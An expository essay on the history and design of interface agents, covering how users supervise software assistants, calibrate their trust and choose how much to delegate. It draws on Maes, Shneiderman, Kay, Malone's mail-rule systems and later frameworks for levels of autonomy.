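# Supervising Software Agents: The User as Manager and the Problem of Trust in Interface Agents

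## Interface agents and the problem of trusting them

An interface agent is a program that helps a person use a computer application, such as a mail reader or a calendar, and can act in the application on the person's behalf. Nicholas Negroponte and Alan Kay proposed the idea in the 1970s and 1980s, and researchers at the MIT Media Laboratory and elsewhere built working prototypes in the 1990s. Such a program changes the user's job. Instead of sorting mail by hand and seeing where each message goes, the user has to judge whether the agent sorted it correctly, usually without having watched. Designers argued for much of the 1990s about whether ordinary people could supervise software in this way, and about what would make it reasonable for them to try.

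### Direct manipulation and its expected limits

Agents were a response to direct manipulation, the style of interface in which the user starts every action, sees its result at once and can reverse it. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, coined the term in 1982 to describe systems that already worked well. Shneiderman and Maes (1997), in *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*, debated the future of the style before two conference audiences. Shneiderman said the successful systems shared rapid, incremental and reversible actions, selection by pointing, and a response on the screen within a tenth of a second. When a user drags a file into a folder, for example, the file moves as the hand moves, and dragging it back undoes the step.

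Shneiderman's example was FilmFinder, a program that shows 1,500 films as points on a chart, with the year along one axis and popularity along the other. The user drags a slider to set a maximum length, and the longer films disappear. When fewer than 25 remain, their titles appear. The screen changes only when the user changes something, so the user always has a good idea why a film has disappeared.

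This clarity requires the user's attention. In the opening of the 1994 article *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload*, preserved in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database, Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory complained that direct manipulation makes the user start every task and monitor every event. Maes thought this would have to change if untrained people were to use the computers and networks that were coming.

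Etzioni and Weld (1995), in *Intelligent Agents on the Internet*, quote two others who had reached the same view by different routes. Kay, who had helped to create the windows and icons of the modern screen, wrote that nobody wants to spend hours searching hundreds of networks for a useful item. He wanted background processes to do the searching while the user managed them, which he called indirect management. Negroponte, a co-founder of the Media Laboratory, compared managing files and filtering mail to making a bed, which he knew how to do but was happy to leave to somebody else. He said he would hand the computer tasks to agents he trusted.

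Maes gave three reasons of her own in the 1997 debate. First, twenty years earlier, a computer had held only what its one user had put there, and nothing changed unless that user changed it. By 1997, computers were connected to a network that changed by the hour. Second, the typical user was no longer a professional but a consumer who could not program a video recorder. Third, people were using computers for more and more tasks and would eventually have to delegate some of them, as people do in an overloaded office. Delegating means giving another party a task and the authority to do it while remaining accountable for the result.

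Henry Lieberman, a colleague of Maes, argued in *Autonomous Interface Agents* (1997) that menus could not keep growing. If each thing a program can do needs its own command, each new ability adds another menu item or button, and he thought designers would soon be unable to add any more.

All of these were forecasts, argued from experience and analogy rather than from measurements of users, and some were stronger than others. One reply to the argument from untrained users is that a better display needs less training, and FilmFinder needs very little. Negroponte's argument about the bed is harder to answer. Maes made the same point about her car, saying she still would not repair the engine if she had a perfect interface for doing so. A better interface does not remove that reason for delegating, though it applies only to jobs that a person would be glad to give up.

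It is less clear how much agents were meant to replace direct manipulation. In a position statement for Maes, Shneiderman and Miller (1997), *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation*, Maes wrote that direct manipulation would "have to give way to some form of delegation" if untrained consumers were to use computers effectively. In the debate she called the two styles complementary, since an agent can suggest a few films but the user will still want to look others up. The milder claim is easier to defend, and under it the user sometimes does the work directly and sometimes supervises an agent that does it.

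### What makes a program an interface agent

In the 1990s people used the word "agent" loosely, and Maes tried to define it by four traits. A software agent is personalized, in that it holds information about one user's habits, preferences and interests. It is proactive, so it can start something without a command. It is long-lived and keeps running while the user does other things. It is also adaptive, following the user's interests as they change. A plain mail reader, which treats all its users alike and acts only when the user clicks, has none of these traits.

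Lieberman defined an agent as a program that its user can regard as an assistant, delegating a task to it instead of commanding each step. Whether a program is an agent or a tool therefore depends partly on who is using it. Lieberman acknowledged that this was controversial, and it does not much help designers decide which kind of program they are building. A second definition in the same paper is easier to apply. An interface agent can change the objects that the user sees on the screen without explicit instruction, and its changes need not match the user's actions one for one. It may observe a user for a long time before acting, or carry out a series of actions after a single click.

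A script also does several things after a single click, but it does the same things each time. Etzioni and Weld thought an agent should choose its actions and their order according to what it finds, and detect for itself when to begin. They therefore did not consider General Magic's products intelligent agents. The company's Telescript language let programmers write programs that moved from one machine to another, but those programs followed a script.

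Telescript belongs to another sense of the word, in which an agent is a piece of distributed software, one of many programs that run independently on different machines. It may never touch anything a user sees. Lieberman distinguished interface agents from autonomous agents, which operate in parallel with their user, and showed that a program can be either without being the other. A tutoring program that comments on a student's work acts in the interface but does not need to run when the student has gone. A program that sends an e-mail whenever a chosen Web page changes is autonomous, but it works outside the interface. Lieberman's program Letizia was both an interface agent and an autonomous one. While its user read one Web page, it searched the pages a few links away and displayed promising ones in a separate window.

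If an agent acts only in front of its user, the user has at least a chance of catching a mistake as it happens. But if the agent also works while the user is busy or away, the user can check that work only afterwards, from the results and perhaps a log.

### From a video to a mail clerk

Many people first met the idea of an interface agent in Apple's *Knowledge Navigator*, a concept video of the late 1980s that showed an agent as a face on a computer screen. At about the same time, Kay described agents in *User Interface* (1989) as processes that act as guide, coach and amanuensis (a secretary who takes dictation). Apple, Hewlett Packard, Digital and the Japanese project FRIEND21 later made more videos. In *A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings*, Kozierok and Maes (1992) observed that these films had made agents a hot topic, but that the artificial intelligence of the day fell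 well short of what they depicted.

The Media Laboratory's prototypes were more modest. *Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) describes a "mail clerk" that handled one user's messages and a "calendar manager" that handled the same user's meetings. A later mail agent, Maxims, worked alongside the popular mail program Eudora and, according to MIT News' *Software agents can smooth users' interactions with computers*, displayed its recommended action for each message in an extra column. It had no face, although Maes had predicted in *Intelligent Software* that agents would appear as "living" entities with animated expressions. By 1997 she agreed with Shneiderman that the most successful agents so far were nearly invisible.

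Suppose the head of a small research group has an assistant modelled on those two prototypes. It files her mail and answers her meeting invitations. For each message, it can consider the sender, the other recipients, the words in the subject line, and whether she has read the message or replied to it. It might detect that she nearly always saves messages from one mailing list in the same folder, and offer to do that. Invitations are more complicated. The assistant can accept, decline, ask for a different time, or agree to attend part of a meeting that overlaps with another. The calendar prototype described each such situation using 32 details about the meeting itself, any meetings it clashed with, and the rest of the user's day and week.

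Filing mail and answering meeting requests are similar to program, since both involve matching a situation to an action, but their mistakes affect the user differently. If the assistant puts a newsletter in the wrong folder, the user can move it back without anyone else knowing. If it declines a meeting with an important visitor, the visitor has read the reply and may have made other plans. Filing mistakes can also be serious, because an urgent message can sit in the wrong folder for a week without the user noticing.

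### Who supplies the knowledge

Designers had three ways to give such an assistant the knowledge it needed. An expert could write its knowledge and rules in advance, as in UCEgo, an agent that helped people use UNIX. The user could write the rules, as in Oval, a system by Malone and Lai in which people built their own mail-sorting agents. Or the agent could program itself by finding patterns in what its user did, which was the Media Laboratory's approach.

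Taken strictly, the four traits of 1997 would exclude some of these programs, since a folder rule written two years ago does not adapt. But Maes and Kozierok treated sets of user-written rules as one approach to building an interface agent, and this broader usage is more helpful because it allows a comparison of all three approaches on the same job. The research head could get her assistant in any of these ways, and each would give her different reasons for relying on it and different things to worry about.

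### Competence and trust

In her 1994 article, Maes set out two problems for builders of interface agents. *Agents*, a set of Brandeis University course notes on the article, quotes both. The first is competence, which concerns how the agent acquires the knowledge it needs to decide when to help, what to help with and how. An agent is competent to the extent that it chooses the right action at the right time for its particular user, so declining every meeting before ten o'clock can be right for one professor and badly wrong for another.

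The second problem is trust. Maes asked how to guarantee that the user feels comfortable delegating tasks to the agent. Trust here means the user's willingness to rely on the agent without checking each action. Without it, even a competent agent saves no time. If the research head rereads every message her software assistant has filed, she spends as much time as she would filing them herself, and she also has to look after the program.

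Comfort is a weak test, however, because people can feel comfortable with an unreliable assistant, particularly if they don't see its mistakes, and uneasy about a good one. A more demanding goal is calibrated trust, which matches how reliable the agent is on the task at hand. Middleton (2002), in *Interface agents*, a review of several dozen systems, reports figures for MailCat, a program that proposed folders for incoming mail. When it offered a single folder, it was right 60 to 80 per cent of the time; when it offered three, the right one was among them 80 to 98 per cent of the time. A user with calibrated trust would rely on MailCat for a short list of folders but would not let it file everything unattended, since it would misfile 20 to 40 per cent of the messages.

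Users also need to calibrate their trust for each kind of task, as well as for the whole program. The research head's assistant may be excellent with mailing lists and poor with invitations from strangers, and an average over the two would mislead her about both. She needs some idea of its limits. Maes came close to this point in 1997, when she said that collaboration with an agent can succeed only if the user can understand and trust it, and that the user should understand its limitations as well as what it does. She also said that users should be able to turn over control without ever feeling out of control. Shneiderman, who saw the user's responsibility as the central issue, welcomed these principles and said that most work on agents ignored them.

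Making an agent more capable can make it harder to trust. Maes and Kozierok thought it was a bad idea to give users an agent that is sophisticated and autonomous from the start, and they credited Shneiderman with a convincing argument that it would leave users feeling a loss of control and understanding. Middleton's review contains a little evidence for this worry. Eager, a program that watched for repetitive actions in Apple's HyperCard and offered to complete them, made its users feel they were losing control. It also automated some small, irrelevant patterns.

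Reviewing the field nearly a decade after the first Media Laboratory prototypes, Middleton still listed building trust and deciding how much control to delegate among its open challenges. The review found very little research on how agents could best help their users, and no consistent method across user trials. MailCat's accuracy scores measure how often the program chose the right folder, but they don't measure whether users could tell when it chose the wrong one.

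## The user as worker and the user as manager

When the research head hands her mail to an assistant, she has to decide how carefully to check its work. Managers face the same problem with their staff, so several writers on interface agents turned to ideas from management.

### Tools to manipulate and agents to manage

Kay drew the comparison in *Alan Kay interviewed for the TV series* (1990), recorded for the documentary *The Machine that Changed the World*. He said that people have extended themselves in two ways. One is through tools, which for him included language and mathematics as well as levers and wheels. A tool extends a gesture, and its user watches it while manipulating it. The other way is by getting somebody else to take on their goals. Kay cited Lewis Mumford's remark that for most of history the moving parts of most machinery were human beings. He defined an agent as anything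 that can take on a person's goals and act on that person's behalf, and said that people manage agents rather than manipulating them as they do tools.

A user working with a tool sees the result of each small action and can adjust the next one. A user managing an agent loses this feedback. Kay wanted agents to pursue their user's goals while the user was away, so the user knows what she asked for and sees the result, but not the steps in between.

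Kay did not think an agent had to be clever. His examples included shepherd dogs, horses and thermostats. A thermostat is easy to supervise because anyone in the room can feel whether it is working. Another of his examples, a program that assembled a personal newspaper, is harder to supervise. Kay said somebody had built it about ten years earlier. It searched news sources all night and had the paper ready for its reader by breakfast, with headlines that could cover a cancelled meeting as well as fighting in Afghanistan. The program needed little intelligence, and its main strength was that it could work around the clock. Its reader can easily judge the articles it chose, but to judge what it left out, she would have to search the sources herself, which is the work she delegated to the program.

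Kay made trust the central issue in a chapter for *The Art of Human-Computer Interface Design*, a collection edited by Brenda Laurel. Parry's *Manipulation versus management, tools versus agents* reports Kay's view that people most want to know how far they can trust an agent, and care less about how powerful it is. The agent therefore has to explain itself well enough for its user to be confident that it is working for her and has not escaped her control. Kay also expected agents to spread fastest where mistakes are easy to undo.

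Trust depends partly on power, because nobody should trust an agent that usually fails. But an invented example suggests why Kay put trust first. Suppose one assistant files 100 messages and gets 95 right, with the five mistakes scattered at random. Another files only the 60 that come from mailing lists, gets them all right, and leaves the other 40 alone. The first assistant is more powerful, but if a lost message would matter, its user has to look through all 100 to find the mistakes. The second assistant's user has only 40 messages to deal with.

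Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for his work on virtual reality, thought the move from tools to agents was a mistake. In *Agents of Alienation*, he argued that people can tell whether a tool is good but make allowances for an agent. He also thought programmers built agents because good interfaces were harder to write. He would have been satisfied if users could edit what an agent did, but he believed such an agent would no longer be autonomous.

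That last step does not follow. Crowston and Malone (1988), in *Computational agents to support cooperative work*, had already described "semiautonomous" agents, which handle messages without their user's attention but let the user inspect and change their rules at any time. Similarly, an office assistant can accept new instructions and still save the manager work. Lanier's point about judging quality is stronger. In the breakfast newspaper example, even if the reader could edit the program's profile of her interests, she still wouldn't see what she had missed.

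### What delegation costs

In *Delegating to Software Agents* (1997), Allen Milewski and Steven Lewis took the comparison with management further by reviewing research on how human managers delegate and asking what it implied for the design of agents. They did not run an experiment with agents, so their conclusions about software depend on how closely working with a program resembles working with a person.

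Delegating a task means handing over authority, and some tasks need much more of it than others. A command to sort messages by date needs hardly any, because it leaves nothing to decide. But if the head of the research group lets her software assistant answer invitations, she authorises it to commit her time, and she has to apologise if it offends a visitor. In remarks from 1995 collected by Elon University, Maes predicted that people would argue about who was responsible when an agent bought something its user did not want.

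Human managers often avoid delegating, which Milewski and Lewis attributed partly to the work it adds. The manager has to assess whether the other party is competent, explain the task, and monitor its progress. She may also worry about it, which they counted as another burden. She avoids all of this when she does the job herself, so a small job can be quicker to do than to delegate.

Crowston and Malone had approached the same costs through economics. Agency theory describes an organisation as a set of relationships between principals and the agents they depend on to act for them. The principal does not know everything the agent knows and cannot be sure that the agent will act in her interest, so she spends money on monitoring or incentives. Crowston and Malone thought software could reduce these costs, because a program has no interests of its own and can be made to match its principal's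 values more precisely. They added that a perfect match might not be worth the effort. For example, teaching the assistant all of the research head's preferences about lunch meetings could take longer than rescheduling the occasional lunch.

A simple inequality shows how these costs combine. Let T be the minutes a task takes by hand, E the minutes spent explaining it, and C the minutes spent checking the result. Let p be the share of tasks that still go wrong despite the checking, and L the minutes lost each time one does. Delegation saves time on average when

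E + C + pL < T

As a hypothetical example, suppose the research head takes 5 minutes to handle a scheduling request herself. Explaining it to the assistant takes 1 minute and checking the result takes 1.5. One request in ten still goes wrong, and she spends 20 minutes on apologies and rearrangement each time. Delegation therefore takes her an average of 1 + 1.5 + (0.10 × 20) = 4.5 minutes per request, which saves her half a minute. At a failure rate of 15 per cent, the average rises to 5.5 minutes, and she would do better to handle requests herself. The two options take equal time at a failure rate of 12.5 per cent.

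But she does not know the failure rate. Over twenty requests, she should expect two failures at the lower rate and three at the higher one, a difference that could easily be luck. She could use the assistant for months without knowing whether it was saving her time. Finding out is part of the work of assessing competence, which the inequality leaves out.

Repetition reduces the time she spends explaining each request. If she spends 10 minutes writing a standing instruction that covers 100 requests, that is a tenth of a minute each. Delegation would then take 4.6 minutes per request even at a 15 per cent failure rate, which makes it worthwhile again. Frequent jobs are therefore better suited to delegation, provided they are similar enough for one explanation to cover them.

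In this example, 1.5 minutes of checking saves time overall only if it lowers the failure rate by more than 7.5 percentage points. If it lowers the rate from 25 per cent to 10, it saves an average of 3 minutes, which is more than the 1.5 it takes. If the unchecked rate is already 15 per cent, checking saves only 1 minute, and she would be better off not checking. The immediate benefit of checking therefore shrinks as the agent improves. But checking is also how she learns the failure rate, and if she stops, she may not notice when the agent gets worse.

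The calculation also leaves out anxiety, and because it uses averages, a slight chance of losing the group's main funder can count the same as frequent small annoyances. It also assumes that she would otherwise do the task herself, but nobody would have stayed up all night compiling Kay's newspaper by hand. For a job like that, the user has to weigh the time and trouble of delegating against the value of the result, which is much harder to measure in minutes.

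### Control before, during and after the work

A manager can reduce the risk of failure by controlling the work. Milewski and Lewis distinguished controls that apply before, during and after the work. The research head could use all three kinds with her assistant.

Before the agent starts, the user can tell it what she wants and limit what it may do. She might let it accept meetings of up to an hour with members of her own group, but forbid it to agree to any travel. These limits take no further effort once she has set them, but they protect her only in situations she thought of. The agent might accept a two-day video conference, for example, because it involves no travel.

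While the assistant works, she can follow its progress, answer its questions and stop it. It could show her each draft reply and wait for her decision. This would catch mistakes she did not foresee, but the interruptions could become so frequent that she might as well answer the invitations herself.

Afterwards, she can review what the assistant did, repair mistakes and change her instructions. Review works well for filing newsletters, because she can check a day's filing in a minute or two and move anything misfiled. It comes too late for a refusal that has already reached the visitor, though it may prevent the next one.

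Software can also take over some of the monitoring. Crowston and Malone described an agent that would help a project manager keep track of other people's work by receiving copies of the messages in which they agreed a deadline or announced that they had finished. If a deadline passed with no announcement, the agent would write to the person responsible and ask what had happened. If the work was already done, the agent might not need to tell the manager. Otherwise it would pass on the reason for the delay and the new date. The manager would hear only about tasks that were actually late, so monitoring would take almost none of her attention. She would still be relying on people's replies, since the agent could not check whether a task that somebody called finished had been done well.

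All of these controls depend on the user being in charge. Crowston and Malone warned that an employer could instead install a program that serves the company and use it to control the employee who works with it. The employee may then have to supervise the program without the authority to change its goals. They thought agents would work best, and be accepted most readily, when the direct user was also the principal.

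### How far the comparison with a subordinate holds

Parry doubts the suggestion, implicit in the word "manager", that a user can come to trust a program the way a manager comes to trust an employee. Parry points out that people share context with their colleagues, belong to social structures that hold them accountable, and see over time how their colleagues' judgements turn out. Parry argues that none of these mechanisms exists for AI agents. This is too sweeping, since a user can watch how an agent's decisions turn out, though that may not give her good reason to trust it. Still, several of the usual reasons for trusting an employee are weaker or absent with a program.

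A human assistant comes with references and has a reputation to protect. A program can also have a reputation, based on reviews and other users' experience. But that reputation is for the product in general, and an agent that adapts to each user may behave differently for the research head than it did for the reviewers.

An employee also wants to do well so that she can keep her job or get a better one. Crowston and Malone saw it as an advantage that software agents have no such interests, and they were partly right, because a mail program will not slack off or pad its expenses. But a manager also can't make the program more careful by offering a bonus or threatening dismissal. And a program with no interests of its own may still serve its supplier rather than its user. Crowston and Malone imagined sellers' agents that would search credit card histories for likely customers, and a shopper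 who relied on an agent provided by a shop would have good reason to ask whether it favoured the shop.

A human assistant also picks up things without being told. Someone who has worked in the research group for a year may know that a name on an invitation belongs to the group's main funder. The Media Laboratory's calendar agent worked from a fixed list of 32 details, and if the sender's importance to the group's budget was not among them, the agent could not have learned it from experience. Present-day agents built on language models have a great deal of general knowledge, but they have no access to what the funder said to the research head in the corridor last week unless somebody has written it down where they can read it.

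A good human assistant would also object to odd instructions. If told to decline all of Thursday's meetings, she might ask whether that included the one with the funder, whereas a simple mail rule would decline them all without asking. Current agents have narrowed this gap because they can ask questions and refuse requests in ordinary language. The user still depends on the agent to recognise that an instruction is odd, and an agent without the relevant context is likely to miss the cases where a colleague would have spoken up.

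One advantage of software is that it can keep a complete log of its actions, which no human assistant does. The research head can use the log to find out exactly which messages the program moved on Tuesday, although the log may not show why. The time she spends reading it counts as checking.

A program that follows fixed rules also responds the same way to the same input. Before giving such an assistant any authority, the research head can run it on last month's mail and compare its choices with her own, which she could not do with a job applicant. The test is less conclusive for an agent that keeps learning, because next month's version will differ from the one she tested, and for agents built on language models, because they may respond differently to the same request.

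Predictable behaviour can be a weakness when other people have reason to exploit it. Crowston and Malone described a program that bargains for a buyer. If the seller asks x and the buyer will pay at most y, the program offers 2y − x, which puts the buyer's limit halfway between the two prices. With a limit of $100 and an asking price of $120, it offers $80. A seller who knew the rule could average $120 and $80 and learn the buyer's limit from a single offer. Crowston and Malone therefore expected people to keep such rules extremely secret, and suggested adding some randomness. Randomness would also make the program harder for its own user to test.

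The other great advantage is undo, which works best when an action's effects stay inside the computer. The research head can put every misfiled message back where it was, which most managers couldn't do after a week of bad filing on paper. But once the visitor has read a refusal, she cannot undo that.

The visitor may also object to dealing with a program at all. Crowston and Malone observed that using an agent signals to the other person how important the principal thinks the message is. They wrote that a dean's secretary may reasonably telephone a professor to ask for the names of tenure reviewers, but should not give the professor the result of a tenure decision. By the same reasoning, the research head's assistant could decline an invitation for a good reason, in good English, and still give offence. A failure rate based only on wrong decisions would not include such cases.

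Crowston and Malone wanted people affected by an agent's actions to be able to appeal to the principal. They complained of billing systems that kept demanding payment while ignoring the customer's replies. They argued that an agent should respond to every reply and pass on those it could not handle. This takes up some of the time the principal hoped to save. It also gives her information that a log of the agent's actions might not contain, since the person who received a bad decision is often the first to notice it.

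### Different kinds of supervisor

Managers supervise people to very different degrees, from approving every letter to reading an annual report. Engineers had begun to classify the equivalent range for machines well before interface agents arrived. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles, published a scale of ten levels of automation.

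At level one, the human does the whole job until handing it to the computer to carry out. At level two the computer works out the options, at level three it suggests one, and at level four it selects an action that the human may or may not take. At level five it carries out the action if the human approves, and at level six it informs the human in time to stop it. At level seven it does the whole job and then reports what it did, and at level eight it reports only if asked. At level nine the computer decides whether to tell the human, and at level ten it also decides whether to do the job.

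The human can prevent the action at both level five and level six, but the levels differ in what happens if she does not respond. Suppose the assistant has drafted a refusal to the visitor while the research head is on a long flight. At level five the draft waits until she lands. At level six it goes out once the time for objecting has passed, so she has real control only if she is likely to see the draft before then.

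One number cannot describe a whole assistant, because the same program might file newsletters at level seven and handle invitations at level five. The scale also combines several questions, including who chooses the action and who is told about it. A designer might want a program that decides whether to do a job but always reports what it did, and no level on the scale describes such a program.

AI agents built on language models have made the human side of these arrangements a practical concern again. In MIT Media Lab's *AI agents are here. How much should we let them do*, Maes remains optimistic about automating personal tasks, but she calls the engineers building the new agents "extremely naive" about how people and computers interact. She thinks they have optimised their systems from a technical point of view, and that their recklessness could bring on another AI winter, when interest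 and funding collapse.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels, each named after the role it gives the user. The last column of the table applies these roles to the research head's assistant as an illustration.

| User's role | What the agent does | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps when asked | Directs the work and makes the decisions | It drafts a reply when she asks for one |
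| Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Shares the work and can take over any part | They divide up the invitations to a workshop |
| Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice | Supplies knowledge and preferences | It plans the workshop and asks which speakers matter most |
| Approver | Works alone except in risky or specified cases | Approves or rejects in those cases | It sends routine replies but asks before refusing a visitor |
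| Observer | Works without needing the user | Monitors, and can stop it in an emergency | It answers every invitation while she reads the log |

Kay's distinction between manipulating and managing divides the roles in this table. An operator is close to a tool user, since little happens until she asks for it. A consultant or an approver is recognisably a manager. The observer's position is more awkward because, if she can only control the agent by switching it off, she remains accountable for many decisions she had no practical opportunity to influence.

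Feng, McDonald and Zhang treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. Designers can make a very capable agent wait for approval, or let a poor one change a calendar without asking. This separation is useful because it stops designers from assuming that each improvement in an agent should reduce the user's role. In the earlier calculation, a lower failure rate strengthened the case for leaving the assistant alone, but less harmful failures would do the same. The research head might therefore reasonably remain an approver for visitors long after becoming an observer for newsletters.

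The approver's role seems to offer a good compromise because the user sees only the cases that need her, provided somebody has correctly decided which cases those are. At Sheridan and Verplank's fifth level, every action needs the human's approval. Feng, McDonald and Zhang's approver sees only a selection, so if the assistant fails to recognise the visitor's invitation as important, it will send the refusal without asking her. She also has to read what she approves, which becomes harder as the requests pile up.

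## Agents that follow instructions written in advance

An assistant that asks for approval only in important cases needs a way to recognise them. Its supplier can write instructions for this before selling the program, or the research head can write her own. Either way, someone has to predict what mail she will receive and decide how the assistant should handle it.

### What is new to the agent and what is new to the user

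An unfamiliar situation is one unlike those the agent's rules or examples cover. An unfamiliar action is one the user has not seen the agent take and does not expect. Either can occur without the other.

Suppose the supplier has included a rule that declines any invitation that clashes with a meeting the user has already accepted. For a month no invitations clash, and the research head sees the assistant only file newsletters. Then one does, and the assistant sends a refusal in her name. The supplier wrote the rule for exactly this case, but the refusal startles her because she has never seen the assistant send one.

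A rule that the user wrote herself can also have effects she did not expect. *How Do Experienced Information Lens Users Use Rules?* (Mackay, Malone and colleagues, 1989), a study of an experimental mail program from MIT, mentions a rule that looked for the letters "AI" in the address of a message. It picked out the lists AI, AI-digest and AI-interest, but also a list called Sailing. Nobody had considered that list when writing the rule, but the program responded with the same action it performed all day.

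The user can notice an unfamiliar action, though perhaps too late to stop it. A familiar action in an unfamiliar situation is harder to notice because the program appears to be working normally.

### UCEgo and the expert's knowledge

UCEgo was part of the UNIX Consultant, or UC, which Robert Wilensky's group at the University of California, Berkeley, built in the 1980s to advise newcomers to the UNIX operating system. Users typed questions in English and UC replied in English. If someone asked how to delete a file, UC named the command "rm" and gave an example.

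*Intelligent Agents as a Basis for Natural Language Interfaces* (Chin, 1988) explains how UCEgo decided what UC should try to do in each conversation. UCEgo started with a few permanent motives, such as helping the user and being polite. It also had about fifty small routines called daemons, each triggered by one type of situation. When triggered, a daemon gave UCEgo a new goal or suggested a plan for an existing one. Chin had stored these plans in advance as outlines, indexed by the circumstances that suited them, so UCEgo never had to search through unsuitable ones. If two goals conflicted, UCEgo formed a further goal of resolving the conflict.

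Wilensky, Chin and colleagues, in *The Berkeley UNIX Consultant Project*, describe a user who asked how to crash the system. UCEgo adopted two conflicting goals, to tell the user and to protect the system. It gave priority to protecting the system, and UC apologised that it could not say. UC could also correct its users. When one asked what the command "ls -v" did, UC replied that "ls" had no such option, although the literal answer was that "ls" would ignore the option and list the directory.

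UC could not run commands, so it could surprise users only by what it said. Wilensky and colleagues chose to build a consultant partly because the job was "fail-soft", meaning that a consultant can be useful even if it cannot always help. They thought this was less true of a program that stands between the user and the computer, because its failures leave the user with little recourse. Failures are worse still in an assistant that answers invitations, because they affect other people.

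Maes and Kozierok used UCEgo as their example of an agent whose knowledge comes from an expert. One of their objections to this approach was that the expert has to enter a huge amount of knowledge about each application and can reuse little of it in the next. Chin's figures support this objection. UC's knowledge filled about 200 diagrams, with some 1,000 objects and events and 2,000 relations between them. This covered only part of what UNIX could do with files, and Chin called even that coverage "quite haphazard". It included nothing on mail or text editors. Chin estimated that solving a reasonable share of users' problems would take several orders of magnitude more knowledge.

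They also objected that the agent's knowledge is fixed and nobody can adapt it to a particular user. UC was more flexible than this suggests. It judged each user's expertise from the questions they asked. Someone who began by asking how to delete a file later got a full explanation of the command "rwho", while someone who began with a technical question was told only that it was like "who" but covered the whole network. An expert could also teach UC new commands in conversation. In one session, UC could not say how to print a file. The expert told it that "lpr" prints files, it asked where the output went, and afterwards it could answer the question.

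A category such as "novice" does not describe how a particular person works. The teaching component could learn only commands that resembled ones UC already knew, and UCEgo had no way to learn that a new situation called for a new goal. Chin saw that such learning would be difficult, because an agent that has learned to put out a burning tree should also put out other burning trees, but not the burners on a stove.

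The deepest objection is that an agent's knowledge may never be complete. Maes and Kozierok doubted that anyone could give an agent enough knowledge to make sense of everything its user does, because people are not always rational, unexpected things happen and organisations change. UC's designers ran into a small example of this when they found that UC gave no answer the second time a user asked the same question. After answering a question, UC recorded that the user now knew the answer, and before answering, it removed anything the user already knew. Each rule was sensible by itself, but the designers had not foreseen that together they would delete the whole reply. Wilensky and colleagues planned to add another daemon to detect repeated questions, which would fix that fault but not prevent other unforeseen ones.

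UC was a research prototype, so its gaps don't show what a well-funded product could have achieved. Maes and Kozierok also accepted that where different users repeat the same behaviour, expert knowledge might work better than learning. UNIX advice suited UCEgo because the command that deletes a file is the same for everybody. Filing mail is different because the right folder for a message depends on whose mail it is, which no supplier can know in advance.

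Shneiderman's warning about a loss of control and understanding applies to any expert-written agent that is sophisticated from the start, because all of its actions are unfamiliar to the user on the first day. A supplier could reduce this problem by switching on the agent's abilities one at a time, starting with newsletters and adding invitations a month later. The research head would then get to know the agent gradually, but it would still have no more information about her than when she bought it.

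### Rules that users write for themselves

Thomas Malone's group at MIT built systems in which users wrote the rules themselves. The first, Information Lens, sorted mail. Its successor, Object Lens (later renamed Oval), could also handle records of people, tasks and meetings. In *Object Lens*, Lai, Malone and Yu (1988) compared the system to a spreadsheet because it gave people who were not programmers a limited set of abilities they could combine themselves.

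To write a mail rule, the user fills in only the relevant fields of a form that looks like a blank message, then chooses an action. One rule in Information Lens moved messages with "Want-Ads" in the address field and "Car" in the subject field to a folder called Car. In Object Lens, the user collects such rules into an agent and chooses what triggers it, such as the arrival of new mail, a particular time of day or her own command. The agent then compares each message with the rules and carries out the action of any rule that matches.

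A message that matches no rule stays in the inbox, and the user deals with it as she would have without the agent. This makes one type of unfamiliar situation fairly harmless. One person in Mackay's study let unmatched messages build up and looked through them for ideas for new rules. The greater danger is a message that matches a rule by accident, as the messages from the sailing list did.

Maes and Kozierok thought this approach demanded too much insight and effort from the user. She must notice that an agent could help, take the initiative to create it, state what she knows in an abstract language, and update the rules as her work changes.

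Mackay and colleagues provide good evidence about the third of these. They followed the use of Information Lens for eighteen months at a corporate research laboratory where people received 30 to 35 messages a day. They analysed the rules of 13 people who had used the latest version for at least three months, including six scientists with no formal training in computer science. The 13 had written 190 rules in total, and no one mentioned any difficulty writing them. One non-programmer said, "You just go into the boxes and type whatever you want."

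Users also took more care when a mistake would do more harm. Of the rules that deleted messages, 60 per cent tested more than one field, compared with 32 per cent of the rules that moved messages to a folder. The program drew a line through a deleted message and left it on the screen for a while, so the user could still recover it.

The evidence is weaker that users will notice when an agent could help and then create one. All 13 users were volunteers who used e-mail heavily, and the analysis left out people who had stopped using the program. Most of those had moved to computers that could not run it, but two had not found it useful enough to continue. Even one committed user let his inbox grow to more than 1,100 messages before he tried, almost by accident, two rules that he later said "changed my life". He already knew how to write rules, but it took him many months to think of the ones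 he needed.

Another system was meant to make delegation easier by letting users describe a job in the program that would do it. In *The Envoy Framework*, Palaniappan, Yankelovich and colleagues thought that busy people might be unable or unwilling to write rules. Instead, the user opens an ordinary application, such as a document search program, and gives it a "mission", such as repeating a search every week. A personal agent called an Envoy keeps the schedule, starts the application when needed and tells the user about the results by e-mail or an on-screen alert. The user can also open a list of all her active missions and their reports, which helps with maintenance because forgotten instructions still appear there.

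Palaniappan and colleagues also cite an experiment in favour of agents that users program themselves. Gifford and Fracomano evaluated a news service called the Clipping Service and found that such an agent was better at retrieving information of interest to its user than the user was when searching for it. This is stronger evidence than showing that people can write rules, because it compares the agent's work with the user's own. But mistakes in news retrieval do little harm, since an irrelevant article takes a moment to discard and a missed one often leaves the user no worse off than having no agent. The research head therefore can't conclude from this result whether her rules should answer invitations.

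### How a correct rule comes to do harm

Maintenance is the hardest of the four demands to meet, because nothing tells the user when it is due. Suppose the research head notices in January that she gets about 40 messages a month from a mailing list called building-notices, all about lifts, catering and lost umbrellas. She writes a rule that moves anything addressed to the list into a folder called Building. The rule saves her 20 minutes a month, at half a minute per message, and for five months she misses nothing important.

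In June the facilities office closes its separate list for urgent warnings and starts sending them to building-notices. One of them is a warning that the power will be off over the weekend. The rule moves it to the Building folder, and the group loses a two-week computation running on its machines.

The rule hasn't changed since January and still works exactly as she specified. But someone in another office, who has never heard of her rule, changed what the address means. She has no reason to suspect a problem because the folder fills up at about its usual rate. The rule would have passed a test in January on all her old mail.

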